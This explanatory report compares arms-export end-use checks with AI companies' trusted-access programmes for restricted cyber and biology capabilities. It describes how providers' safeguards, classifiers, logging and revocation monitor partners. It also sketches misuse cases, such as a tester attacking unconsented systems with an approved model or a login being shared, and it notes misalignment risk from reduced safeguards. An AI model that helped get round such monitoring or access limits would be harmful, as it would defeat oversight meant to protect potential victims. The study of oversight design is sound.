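# Verifying how vetted partners use restricted AI capabilities, and what arms-export controls teach about it

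## What is end-use verification, and what do AI companies restrict?

End-use verification is how a supplier checks whether a dangerous good is still with the buyer it approved, and whether that buyer guards it and uses it as agreed. Governments that export arms have long done this through paperwork before a sale and sometimes through inspections after it. AI companies now have a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the GPT and Claude models, withhold some cybersecurity and biology capabilities from the public and offer them to organisations they have vetted. These arrangements, called trusted-access programmes, give approved users capabilities or reduced safeguards that other customers do not get. Vetting establishes who an applicant is on the day of approval, but not what the applicant does in the months afterwards.

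### End user, end use and diversion

The end user is the person or organisation that finally holds and uses a controlled good or capability, and the end use is what they do with it. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, defines the terms in nearly the same way, as the "ultimate recipient" and the "ultimate application", because arms often pass through several recipients on the way. The US export-rule wording that the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) reproduces excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries, so a shipping firm that temporarily stores a crate of rifles is not the end user. Similarly, if a security company builds an AI model into a product and sells that product, the company is an intermediary and its customers are the end users, even if the AI company doesn't know who they are.

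Exporters usually learn the recipient and intended use of goods from an end-user certificate, a signed statement that usually also includes a promise not to pass the goods on without consent. Some exporters also carry out post-shipment verification, which means checking, often by on-site inspection, that the approved end user still has the goods.

Diversion is harder to define. In a paper on ammunition, the United Nations (2020) acknowledged that no universally agreed definition exists and defined it broadly as movement out of the legal realm, either to an unauthorised end user or for an unlawful end use. The preamble to the *Arms Trade Treaty* (UK government, 2015), the main global agreement on arms transfers, likewise mentions diversion "for unauthorized end use and end users". An example from *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project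 Ploughshares, shows why a broad definition is useful. A state buys weapons exclusively for training and then uses them in security operations. The state still holds the weapons, so an exporter who checks only where they are will find nothing wrong.

Still, using one word for both events makes it hard to say which of them a given check can catch. Below, "diversion" means only the passing of a controlled good or capability to a user who was not approved to have it. Misuse by the approved holder has a separate name, taken from American law.

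### Purpose, transfer and security

Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act requires a foreign government to make three promises before it can buy American arms. It must promise to use them only for the purposes for which the United States supplied them, not to transfer them to anyone outside its own officers, employees and agents without the President's consent, and to guard them about as well as the US government would. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, calls the corresponding breaches purpose, transfer and security violations.

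A purpose violation occurs when an approved holder uses the good for something the supplier did not authorise. The Act permits sales for internal security, legitimate self-defence, regional or United Nations collective measures, and public works in poorer countries. On 2 April 1982 Argentina used US-supplied equipment to occupy the Falkland Islands, a British territory. The arms stayed with the approved end user throughout. Four weeks later the State Department told Congress that Argentina "may" have substantially violated its agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*. No formal finding followed, so this is a suspected violation. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Act does not define "internal security" or "legitimate self-defense". To establish a purpose violation, someone must therefore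 learn what the holder did and then decide whether the permission covered it.

A transfer violation occurs when the holder passes the good to someone without authorisation. GAO describes two incidents in one country in which a hostile group outside the government was operating vehicles that the United States had provided. The State Department judged both to be transfer violations. Besides gifts and sales, the statute forbids "permitting any use" by outsiders. A government that lends a vehicle to an outsider and gets it back has therefore broken the rule, even though a later inspection would find the right number of vehicles.

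A security violation is a failure to protect the good from loss, theft or tampering. The State Department confirmed one after a partner moved US-provided fighter jets to bases that the United States had not approved and flew them from there. The holder breaks its promise by exposing the aircraft to these risks, even if no outsider touches them.

The same distinction applies fairly well to AI. A firm with approved access to a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws could commit any of the three violations. It commits a purpose violation if one of its penetration testers, who attack clients' systems to find weak points, uses the model against a company that never gave permission. The tester is an approved user on the right account, and the requests look much the same as those on a legitimate job. The firm commits a transfer violation if an employee gives the login to a friend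 at another company. The statute's phrase about permitting use fits this case rather well, since only a password has to change hands. The firm commits a security violation if it leaves its credentials somewhere a criminal can find them, and one does.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has conditions that address the first two cases. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share or sell their access. For the third case, OpenAI requires individual members to register a physical security key, a small device without which a stolen password is of little use.

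To an AI company, a shared login and a stolen one can look identical, because in both cases a stranger is using an approved account. Only the first involves the account holder's consent, which the traffic may not reveal. The company's response depends on which happened. A partner that sold its access has shown it cannot be trusted with more, while a partner that suffered a theft may need only new credentials and better security habits. Theft alone does not prove carelessness, since a determined intruder sometimes gets past every reasonable precaution.

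### What the companies hold back, and why they lend it out

These programmes mostly offer reduced safeguards. Safeguards are the training and automated filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes both: the company trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and uses classifiers to watch for signs of suspicious activity. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026), in its account of Anthropic's biology filters, explains that a classifier is a small AI system that flags risky requests. In August 2026, when a user asked Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 for help in virology, toxicology or molecular design, the system switched to another model, Opus 5.

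These filters struggle with dual use, where the same knowledge or tool serves legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may intend to repair the code, or may have copied it from a company they plan to break into. Biology has the same problem, and The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that bad actors exploit it by disguising dangerous requests as ordinary research. A filter that relies only on the wording of a request must either block some honest people or help some dishonest ones.

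Much of the burden of current restrictions falls on legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial biology work. Anthropic went further, blocking all professional biology and drug-development queries on its Fable models. Its *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan, with the US government, to give life scientists access to its more permissive Mythos-class models instead.

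The argument for giving vetted partners a model that refuses less is that refusals delay defenders who have no time to spare. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) predicts that attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and concludes that trusted defenders should get strong models first. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, also from OpenAI, makes a similar case for biology, citing new therapies, diagnostics and preparation for public-health emergencies. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the access, but the Axios report supports its complaint about refusals. OpenAI also concedes that reducing safeguards adds risk from both misuse and misalignment, in which the model acts in ways its users did not intend.

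Besides the benefits, the argument assumes that the company can tell defenders from attackers, both when it grants access and afterward. The wording of a request isn't enough to tell them apart, so the company looks at the person making it. Arms exporters have the same problem. Rifles are dual-use in much the same way, so exporters have never been able to decide a sale by examining the rifle.

Some partners receive a separate model, while others receive the public model with some safeguards removed. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws, build attacks from them and refuse less often, and offers it only through its Daybreak programme. It also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*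 states that Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only trusted-access partners can use, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. In such cases, the model sold to the public already has the dangerous capability, safeguards restrict its use, and the company decides which partners have those safeguards loosened.

### A rifle leaves, a hosted model stays

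The comparison with arms has an obvious weak point. An exporter loses control of a rifle on delivery, and anyone who picks it up can fire it. From then on, the exporter depends on promises, visits and whatever the buyer chooses to show.

Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also run it without the developer. In one respect, passing on weights is harder to detect than passing on rifles, because the holder can give away a copy and keep the original, so a later inspection finds nothing missing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted-access programmes normally give partners hosted access instead of the weights, which means that the model runs on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud provider. Each request goes to those servers, where safeguards examine it before the model computes an answer.

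The supplier is therefore present at every use, unlike an arms exporter, and can set terms each time. OpenAI says that approval for Daybreak does not lower any refusals unless the user or an administrator's software turns on the reduced safeguards for that request. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its rules for its most capable models, apply even when a customer reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic runs its classifiers on all traffic and by default stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days.

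This could change what a supplier can do about each kind of violation. An inspector who finds a rifle in the right armoury learns little about how it was used last month, whereas the AI company may have a record of the request itself. A partner that never receives the model's weights cannot lose or copy them. Revocation, the withdrawal of access previously granted, does not require anyone to retrieve anything, as recalling a shipment of grenades would. When US export controls briefly applied to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended access and later restored it, HLTH (2026) reported.

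It is unclear how much of this advantage survives in practice. Records help only if they exist and the right people can read them. Some customers want zero data retention, a promise that the provider won't store prompts and outputs after processing a request. Others may get customer-held logs, which are usage records that stay in the customer's storage but are read by the AI company's automated systems. Anthropic began introducing such an option in autumn 2026. Even a complete usage record leaves out some of the most important facts. It can show that a tester probed a particular server, but the permission to probe it is in a separate contract, and the person using the account may not be the person named on it.

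An AI company also loses control of the answers its model sends, just as an exporter loses control of rifles that have left the port. Once the model has sent a partner a working attack, the attack is a file on the partner's computer. The partner can copy it, sell it or use it a year later, and revoking the account will not retrieve it.

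## How do arms exporters check a buyer before delivery?

A government has the most leverage over a buyer before anything ships, because refusing an export licence is far easier than getting weapons back. In the United States, companies that sell arms directly to foreign buyers apply to the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls for a licence. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Export Licensing* (2019) describes one such application in unusual detail.

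### A request to export 400,000 rifles

On 25 July 2017 an American maker of semi-automatic weapons applied to sell the Philippine Bureau of Customs 400,000 rifles, two million magazines and 586 million rounds of ammunition for "military use". The order, worth more than $1 billion, was very large for a customs service. Licensing officers had sent back two earlier versions of the application because of errors.

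The directorate's written procedures require an application to give street addresses, a single country of final destination, and a specific purpose, and to include a purchase order or similar document whose quantities and values match the form. A licensing officer read the third version the next day and found that it met all requirements, although the purchase order did not state an end use. On another supporting document, a customs representative had signed as end user and as consignee (the party that receives the shipment), but not on the line for the foreign government. The officer later said that his managers accepted an application as long as the required information appeared somewhere in the package. That might excuse the purchase order but not the missing signature, because the exporter relies on the foreign government to vouch for the buyer.

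### What an end-user certificate proves

When the buyer is a government body, the importing state usually vouches for it by issuing an end-user certificate. A private buyer writes its own end-user statement, which its government should then stamp and sign, although Domit and colleagues note that some governments don't.

A good end-user certificate names the exporter, the end user and the country of final destination. It describes the goods, their quantity or value and their intended use, and is dated and signed by an official whose name and position the exporter can check. Guidelines covering more than 90 states largely agree on these elements, but they differ on whether to include details of middlemen. The West African bloc ECOWAS considers those details essential, while guidance under the Arms Trade Treaty makes them optional.

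A certificate may commit the recipient to using the goods only for the declared purpose, or to keeping them at a particular location. Some exporters prohibit re-export entirely, while others require the recipient to get written consent first. A few certificates permit a particular re-export in advance.

Whether that promise works can depend on its wording. In 2003 Switzerland exported more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern country that had signed a non-re-export declaration. The next year that country donated some of them to another government in the region, which lost them. In 2021 investigators found a Swiss-made grenade in Syria's Aleppo Governorate. The Swiss authorities considered the donation a diversion, but their declaration had not defined "re-export" or distinguished it from a gift or a loan. They rewrote it in 2012 to prohibit gifts as well.

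An exporter should check a certificate in two ways. Authentication establishes that the document is genuine, for example by comparing its signature and stamp with known ones. Verification establishes that its contents are true and that the stated end user and end use are credible. A certificate that passes both checks proves that a responsible official made certain promises, but not that anyone will keep them.

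Some forgers copy details from real certificates. In July 2006 United Nations investigators obtained a certificate, apparently from Burkina Faso, for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets. The forger had based it on a real certificate issued the same day and copied its reference number, so an exporter who checked only whether the number existed would have found that it did. The broker's details were less convincing. The named company had close links to a Hungarian firm with no registered arms-brokering licence, and its supposed director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity someone had apparently stolen. Burkina Faso later confirmed that the certificate was forged, but the real end user remains unknown.

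Authentication helps less when the certificate is genuine but the official who signed it is corrupt. According to the Small Arms Survey (2008), traffickers obtain many certificates from such officials, some of whom also agree to confirm the document if an exporter asks. In those cases, calling the ministry will not expose the bribery.

Vague certificates cause trouble even when they are genuine. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-use documents from 15 countries. Only 35 clearly named an exporting company, and 14 gave its full address and details. Some listed the end user simply as "government". Almost all contained a promise not to re-export, worded in 19 different ways. All 75 came from transfers of arms that were later diverted, and the group had no documents from transfers that went well to compare them with. The sample therefore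 shows that exporting states accepted poor paperwork, but not how common it is or how much of the diversion it caused.

Even a genuine certificate from a close ally may not stop the weapons from being passed on. In February 2016 the same group documented a Bulgarian missile tube in Ramadi, Iraq. Bulgaria had exported it to the United States less than ten weeks earlier, on a certificate that named the United States as the end user. The group concluded that the United States, Saudi Arabia and others had passed on such imported weapons without the exporters' consent, apparently to Syrian opposition forces. It also concluded that Islamic State had then seized or otherwise acquired them.

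Bromley and Griffiths argued in *End-User Certificates* that better standards for issuing and inspecting these certificates would significantly reduce diversion. That seems right for forged and vague certificates. But an exporter needs other information to judge whether a buyer will break its promises. A study for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, concluded that certificates work only as part of a broader system that weighs the risk of diversion at licensing.

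### Screening the parties and assessing the risk

In the American system, that broader assessment begins when the State Department compares the parties on each application with its watch list, an internal database of entities that range from those needing a closer look to those barred from receiving exports. The list had about 295,000 entries in fiscal 2025, and staff reviewed 173,514 name matches that year, according to a summary of the department's annual report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A match may be a coincidence, so staff must first check whether it is the same company. The list also won't include a front company that nobody has come across before.

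The licensing officer then reviews the papers and refers many applications to other parts of the department. The rifle application went to three offices. The human rights bureau deferred to the other two, which approved the sale because current policy did not restrict such goods from going to Philippine customs. That reason concerns foreign policy and does not address whether a customs service had any plausible use for 400,000 rifles, which is the sort of question a diversion assessment should cover.

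Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires every member state involved in a transfer, including importing and transit states, to take measures against diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce it. It may examine the parties, ask for further certificates or assurances, or refuse the export. The states involved must also cooperate and exchange information where appropriate and feasible. Project Ploughshares points out that a member that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which can include warning affected states and opening an investigation.

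The Arms Trade Treaty largely leaves the methods to each government. *Possible Measures to Prevent and Address Diversion*, a paper drawn up by the treaty's members, lists measures that states "may draw from" where these are useful and the states have the resources. It may therefore be hard to accuse a state of a breach if it accepts certificates after a cursory look. Domit and colleagues found that at least 61 of the 70 states with public implementation reports mention using end-use documents, but this doesn't show how thoroughly the states check them. The European Union has a firmer rule, under which its members may grant licences only on "reliable prior knowledge of end use". This generally requires a thoroughly checked certificate or some official authorisation from the destination country. The text as revised in April 2025 also allows members to use other monitoring tools, such as requiring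 end users to agree to specific verification mechanisms.

The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Its duty to monitor end use comes from section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act.

### Blue Lantern sends the question to an embassy

The State Department meets that duty through Blue Lantern, a programme of targeted checks on commercial sales by American companies. The programme dates from 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A separate Defense Department programme, Golden Sentry, covers government-to-government sales, as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* explains.

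A federal regulation, *End-use monitoring*, makes every export under the State Department's arms rules subject to Blue Lantern checks. In fiscal 2021, the department began checks on only 281 of 19,125 authorisations and requests, or about 1%, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2023).

Staff in Washington choose a case when an analyst notices a warning sign in the end user, the goods, the country or the shipping arrangements, when a licensing officer or another agency refers it, or when a party matches the watch list. The National Law Review's summary of the department's fiscal 2020 report lists unfamiliar foreign parties, sensitive technology and unusual shipping patterns as the main concerns.

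Officials in Washington then send a cable to the American embassy in the country concerned, sometimes with specific questions. Before a licence is issued, the embassy tries to confirm that the end user exists, that it ordered the goods and that the details match the application. After shipment, the embassy checks whether the right parties received the goods and are using them as the licence requires. The department can also order a check between approval and shipment if new information raises concerns, but GAO describes this as relatively rare. Since fiscal 2019, officials have also checked whether one foreign company's purchase of another creates a risk of diversion.

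Embassy staff usually begin by writing to the host government or the company. The directorate also recommends visiting the site, especially when it is unfamiliar with the company. A visitor can see how the company stores weapons and keeps its inventory, and may learn who owns it, which a letter might not reveal. The embassy cables its findings to Washington, which closes the case as favourable or unfavourable. If practical obstacles prevent a check and nothing suggests wrongdoing, Washington can close the case as "no action".

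An unfavourable finding means the department could not verify the facts or they did not match the application. The foreign party may have refused to cooperate or lacked secure storage, or the embassy may have been unable to confirm that the party exists. Before approval, the department can deny the application, return it or attach conditions. After approval, it can suspend or revoke the licence. It also updates the watch list, so one unfavourable finding can affect the party's later purchases.

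These checks depend heavily on the embassy officer who handles them. Washington asks for results within 30 days for checks before a licence is issued, and within 45 days for checks after shipment. When the State Department Office of Inspector General visited two posts in 2018, it found one check more than 600 days overdue because a departing diplomat had not handed over the work. The officers responsible at both posts were given the job as an extra duty after they arrived, without prior training. One of them did not tell a firearms dealer that the United States prohibits unauthorised re-export, because she didn't know she was supposed to.

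### The decision on the rifles

Licensing officials can approve an application, approve it with conditions, return it without action, or deny it. The rifle company received approval on 23 August 2017, less than a month after applying. The inspector general's account mentions no embassy check before that date.

The officer who signed had authority to approve sales of up to $50 million. A colleague had assigned him the case because their division chief wanted one person to handle all applications for the Philippines. The law required the department to notify Congress of firearms sales worth $1 million or more. The officer said he had not notified Congress because his screen had dropped the last zero from the value, a fault that neither he nor the auditors could reproduce.

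In October, the manufacturer could not reach its own middleman and asked the embassy in Manila for help. The department then learned that the middleman and a Florida company involved in the deal had "disappeared", and that a Philippine customs officer connected with the deal had lost his job. It revoked the licence on 7 November. These events do not prove that anyone planned to divert the rifles. But the department had found no problem in its own review, and discovered this one because the manufacturer had lost touch with its middleman.

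The auditors found missing information in 20 of the 21 approved applications they examined. Some of these gaps were less serious because managers had relaxed certain requirements without updating the written procedures, but the department should have returned five of the applications to the applicants. By March 2022 it had implemented all the audit's recommendations, including a second signature on licences. The Commerce Department has since taken over exports of semi-automatic firearms, so a similar application would now go there. GAO has urged Commerce to fix staffing gaps in its end-use monitoring.

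### Why 27% is not a diversion rate

Blue Lantern's annual figures are easy to misread. The table compares fiscal 2024 with fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Its figures come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summaries of the department's reports.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks begun | 292 | more than 390 |
| Countries | 70 | 82 |
| Cases closed | 341 | more than 350 |
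| Unfavourable | 123 (36%) | 27% |
| *Causes of unfavourable findings* | | |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information or unreliable party | 27 | 29 |
| Order or receipt not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| Party's existence not confirmed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Unlicensed party | 22 | not listed |
| Unauthorised re-export or retransfer | 4 | not listed |

In fiscal 2025, 27% of just over 350 cases, or roughly 95, had unfavourable findings. The listed causes add up to 118, so some cases must have had more than one cause.

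Most of these causes are not diversion. A company without a secure storeroom may still have every rifle it bought. A refusal to cooperate, now by far the most common cause, could conceal a diversion or mean only that a foreign firm did not want an American diplomat on its premises. Many checks take place before shipment, when there is nothing yet to divert. In fiscal 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 30% of closed cases were unfavourable, but the department documented no actual or potential diversion. It did find three unauthorised re-exports or retransfers, which it evidently counts separately, although goods that reach an unapproved user that way have been diverted in the usual sense.

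The department also picks cases because they look suspicious, so the unfavourable rate among them is probably higher than it would be across all exports. An AI company that reported how many of its investigated accounts it had suspended would create the same problem, unless it also explained how it chose the accounts. However, roughly 99% of export licences receive no check, and a careful smuggler may pass a check. The true diversion rate could be well below 27%, but it cannot be calculated from Blue Lantern's figures.

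The department may have selected different cases, so the fall from 36% to 27% does not show that buyers became more honest. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the checks begun in fiscal 2025, or about 4%.

Few unfavourable findings turn into enforcement cases. GAO found that the programme carried out 4,361 checks between fiscal 2013 and 2021 and referred 85 unfavourable results to the State Department's compliance office. Over the same period, exporters voluntarily reported 8,547 possible violations of their own. Many may have been minor, such as shipping an item that the licence did not cover, but department officials told GAO that voluntary disclosures are the main way they learn of possible violations.

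## How do arms exporters check weapons after delivery?

An exporter needs the buyer's cooperation even to look at weapons after delivery. When the United States government sells arms to another government, it makes this cooperation a term of the sale. The buyer agrees to let American representatives observe the weapons and to answer questions about their use. The Defense Department's monitoring programme for these sales, Golden Sentry, depends on that agreement. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs the programme, and the current rules are in DSCA's *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)*.

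The law sets a fairly modest standard, requiring the programme to provide "reasonable assurance", "to the extent practicable", that recipients respect the limits on use, transfer and security.

### Routine and enhanced monitoring

Most weapons sold this way receive only routine monitoring. Military staff at the American embassy do it during other work, such as visits to a base. They must record an observation at least once a quarter. According to GAO, one check of one American-supplied article is enough, so an embassy in a country with thousands of American vehicles could apparently meet the minimum by looking at four of them a year.

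During one visit that GAO's auditors joined, embassy officials saw helicopters undergoing maintenance and later recorded on a form that they had found no potential violation. Glances like this occasionally reveal a possible violation. One official noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles which suggested that the partner had given them to a unit the United States had not authorised. To notice this, the official had to be in the right place and know what the markings meant.

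Enhanced monitoring covers a smaller group of weapons. In May 2026, DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) tightened the rules for choosing them. A military service that wants to add a weapon to the list must consider whether its loss would expose critical technology or compromise built-in encryption, and whether it would attract terrorists because it is easy to carry and hide, like a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must sign the request. DSCA explains that enhanced monitoring takes up American and partner resources, and the services must review each year whether a weapon still needs it. The list is on a restricted website, so outsiders cannot work out what share of American arms exports it covers.

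Before these weapons are shipped, the military service sends DSCA their serial numbers so that inspectors can later check the buyer's stock against them. The service also inspects the buyer's storage site and cannot deliver the weapons until it has certified the site. If the site falls short, the buyer must fix the problem or compensate for it with another precaution. Night-vision devices are exempt from site certification, but the buyer must follow a written plan for guarding and accounting for them.

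After delivery, embassy staff inspect where the weapons are stored and count them by serial number every year. Only US government employees who are American citizens may do these inspections, though local staff and contractors may do routine ones.

### An inventory of night-vision devices

Suppose an embassy official visits a partner army to count its night-vision devices. The official brings a checklist for the storeroom and a list of serial numbers from DSCA's database, and checks each device against the list. If a device is missing, the partner should have a record that explains why, such as a report of its loss or destruction. The official then enters the results in the database, which marks each device as, for example, active, destroyed or lost.

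Such counts do find losses. Officials at one embassy told GAO that a colleague had found some night-vision devices missing during an inventory. But a count doesn't show whether someone stole, sold or lost a device, and finding that out requires an investigation.

If every device is there, the official knows that the army had them all that day and had not sold any. The count would miss a loan that ended before the visit, and it doesn't show whom soldiers were watching through the devices. In 2022 GAO found that Golden Sentry's activities were not designed to detect unauthorised uses of weapons, and recommended that the Defense Department evaluate whether the programme could give reasonable assurance on this point. Two years later, officials said they were working with the State Department on a study.

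Missiles allow a somewhat better check because they can stay in their containers until someone needs them. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on the containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for signs of tampering. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the container since an official last recorded the seal, whereas a matching serial number only shows that the missile was there on the day of the visit. Seals wouldn't work for night-vision devices that soldiers take out every week.

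Missiles pose a different problem because firing one destroys it. The partner must promptly report any missile it fires in tests, training or combat, and embassy staff must check that it does so. When a missile is missing from the store, an inspector therefore relies partly on the partner's own account of where it went.

### Advance notice and closed sites

DSCA also sends its own teams to assess both the embassy's monitoring and the partner's compliance. It publishes a two-year schedule, and the embassy tells the partner that a visit is coming. About 90 days before a visit, DSCA gives the embassy a list of the weapons it wants to see. At least 15 days before, the embassy and the partner agree on which items the team will observe at each site. DSCA prefers to visit during the partner's own inventory to reduce disruption.

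With so much notice, a partner can correct some violations before the visit, for example by retrieving rifles it has lent out or mending a broken fence. The notice is of little help to a partner that has sold a missile, because it would need a replacement with the same serial number. If intelligence or other reports suggest misuse, DSCA's director can order a check of particular weapons outside the schedule, but the team must still arrange its travel with the country concerned.

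Inspectors can't enter some sites, because of fighting or because the partner won't let them in. Since 2022, DSCA has allowed partners in places it declares hostile to count weapons themselves and send in the records, which may include barcode scans. An American official or an authorised contractor must first check every serial number before the weapons enter the area. The database labels the partner's later counts "Observed by Partner Nation", so readers can at least see that the evidence came from the party being checked.

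By February 2025, DSCA was tracking more than 150 possible violations. Embassy staff had detected many of them, but GAO found that 15 came from partners' own reports and 12 from news or social media. DSCA's compliance visits accounted for four. These visits are much rarer than embassy checks, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that they work badly. The counts do suggest that a supplier should make it easy for partners and outsiders to report problems.

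### Swiss and German inspections

Switzerland inspects less often, and only to check that the buyer is keeping its promise not to re-export the weapons. Since 1 November 2012, it has been able to reserve the right to these on-site checks when it licenses an export. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which handles the licences, carries out these post-shipment verifications with help from the foreign and defence ministries.

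SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025) lists inspections in Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India in 2024. Switzerland made 65 inspections in 40 countries between 2012 and 2024, about five a year. It approved 1,914 export licences in 2024 alone.

These visits were to countries that bought little or no Swiss war materiel in 2024. Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia and Cyprus together received less than 0.6% of that year's exports, which were worth about CHF665 million according to SECO's figures, and India is not listed among the buyers. Germany, the biggest customer, bought 31% and was not inspected that year. That may be a sensible use of a few inspectors, since diversion from Germany is presumably less likely. The percentages don't measure how much Switzerland inspected, because inspectors look for weapons delivered in earlier years.

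SECO's summary lists the countries but not the inspectors' findings. One result became public after the broadcaster SRF requested the report under Swiss transparency rules. In early February 2025, inspectors went to Jordan to look for Swiss weapons. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*, the sales involved rifles, pistols and silencers, and the inspectors could confirm the presence of only slightly more than a third of the equipment.

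Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan did not let the inspectors see certain weapons and that there was "no trace" of some others. This does not show that Jordan had diverted the weapons they could not check. The untraced weapons are more worrying, but neither account gives their number. SECO said it would consider the result when Jordan next applied to buy Swiss weapons, but it was unclear whether there would be any other consequences.

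Swiss inspections may become rarer. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters approved looser export rules (Xinhua, *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules*, 2026). Under Article 18 of the amended law (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial*, 2026), buyers no longer always have to promise not to re-export. The government can demand the promise when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, and will generally waive it for components that go into an international supply chain. Without the promise, Switzerland loses its right to inspect. The government has not yet applied the new rule and could still demand the promise from a buyer such as Jordan.

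Supporters argued that the Swiss defence industry needed the change. Critics feared that it would make Swiss weapons easier for extremists and lawless states to get, according to Keaten (2026), in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners*. The effect on inspections will depend largely on which buyers the government still asks for a promise. If it excuses only close allies with strict controls of their own, it may lose few inspections it would have wanted to make.

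Germany adopted principles for similar inspections in July 2015. The inspections focus on small arms sold to governments outside the European Union, NATO and a few countries that Germany treats like NATO members. Before Germany issues the licence, the buyer agrees in its end-use certificate that Germany may inspect the weapons. German officials made their first visit in 2017, to India, and have since visited at most a few countries a year.

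### Commerce Department checks and the Unverified List

The American programmes for military sales don't cover the large category of goods that the Commerce Department licenses for export. These include dual-use goods, such as semiconductors, and, since 2020, most semi-automatic and non-automatic firearms. The department checks some buyers before it grants a licence and others after shipment, always by visiting the premises of someone in the transaction.

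The party an officer visits need not be the end user. For example, an officer may visit a freight forwarder and confirm that it handles shipments properly without establishing where the goods finally went. GAO describes three possible results: favourable, unfavourable and "unverified", which is used when the officer cannot establish whether the party is legitimate and reliable.

If Commerce cannot verify a company, it may add the company to its public Unverified List. American exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to ship certain goods to that company without a licence. Before shipping it goods that need no licence at all, they must get a signed statement in which the company describes the end use and agrees to cooperate with checks.

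Sometimes the company is willing to receive an officer but its government won't allow the visit. In a policy memo of 7 October 2022, Commerce set deadlines for these cases. If the government has not allowed the check within 60 days of the request, Commerce starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send most American goods to a company on that list, and Commerce often refuses to grant one.

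In December 2022 the Commerce Department moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because it had been unable to check them. It also removed more than twenty Chinese parties from the Unverified List after completing checks on them. The policy penalizes honest companies when their government blocks inspections. But it also means that a government can no longer protect its companies simply by delaying, and it gives those companies a reason to press for access.

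### Gaps in the checks on firearms

These deadlines matter only if Commerce has someone to send, and a February 2025 GAO audit of firearms exports found that it often didn't. Commerce prefers to use export control officers, who have law-enforcement experience and live in the regions they cover. In October 2024 it had 11 such posts abroad, and most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere had no assigned officer. Those two regions accounted for 42% of the firearms applications that Commerce approved in fiscal 2021–23. No officer covered 26 of the 36 countries that the State Department had identified as high risk for the diversion or misuse of firearms.

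Elsewhere, Commerce sends agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks, generally between May and September if the money is available. They know how to investigate, but they are less likely to know the local market. Because they have to plan trips weeks ahead, they rarely carry out pre-license checks, which are due within 14 days.

Commerce asks diplomats to do the remaining checks as a "favor". Many of these diplomats work for the department's own trade-promotion service, whose job is to help American companies sell abroad. Its officers carried out 14 firearms checks in three years. In 11 of them, the officer who did or assisted with the check was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers for an American gun trade show. In two cases, the officer signed the buyer up for the show during the check. GAO did not show that any of these checks reached the wrong result, but an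 officer who is trying to attract a customer has a reason not to find fault with it.

Local embassy employees twice carried out checks alone in a country later classed as high risk. Commerce's rules forbid this except in extraordinary circumstances, and the officials GAO interviewed had not known about it.

Commerce also could not readily tell whether its checks were on time. Its guidance allows 60 days for a check after shipment, but these cases stayed open for 91 days on average. Cases for checks before licensing averaged 159 days. The database recorded when a supervisor opened and closed each case but not when the visit took place, so the delay could have come from slow visits or slow paperwork. Commerce agreed to act on all seven recommendations GAO made to it, including reviewing where it needs officers and setting rules for conflicting duties.

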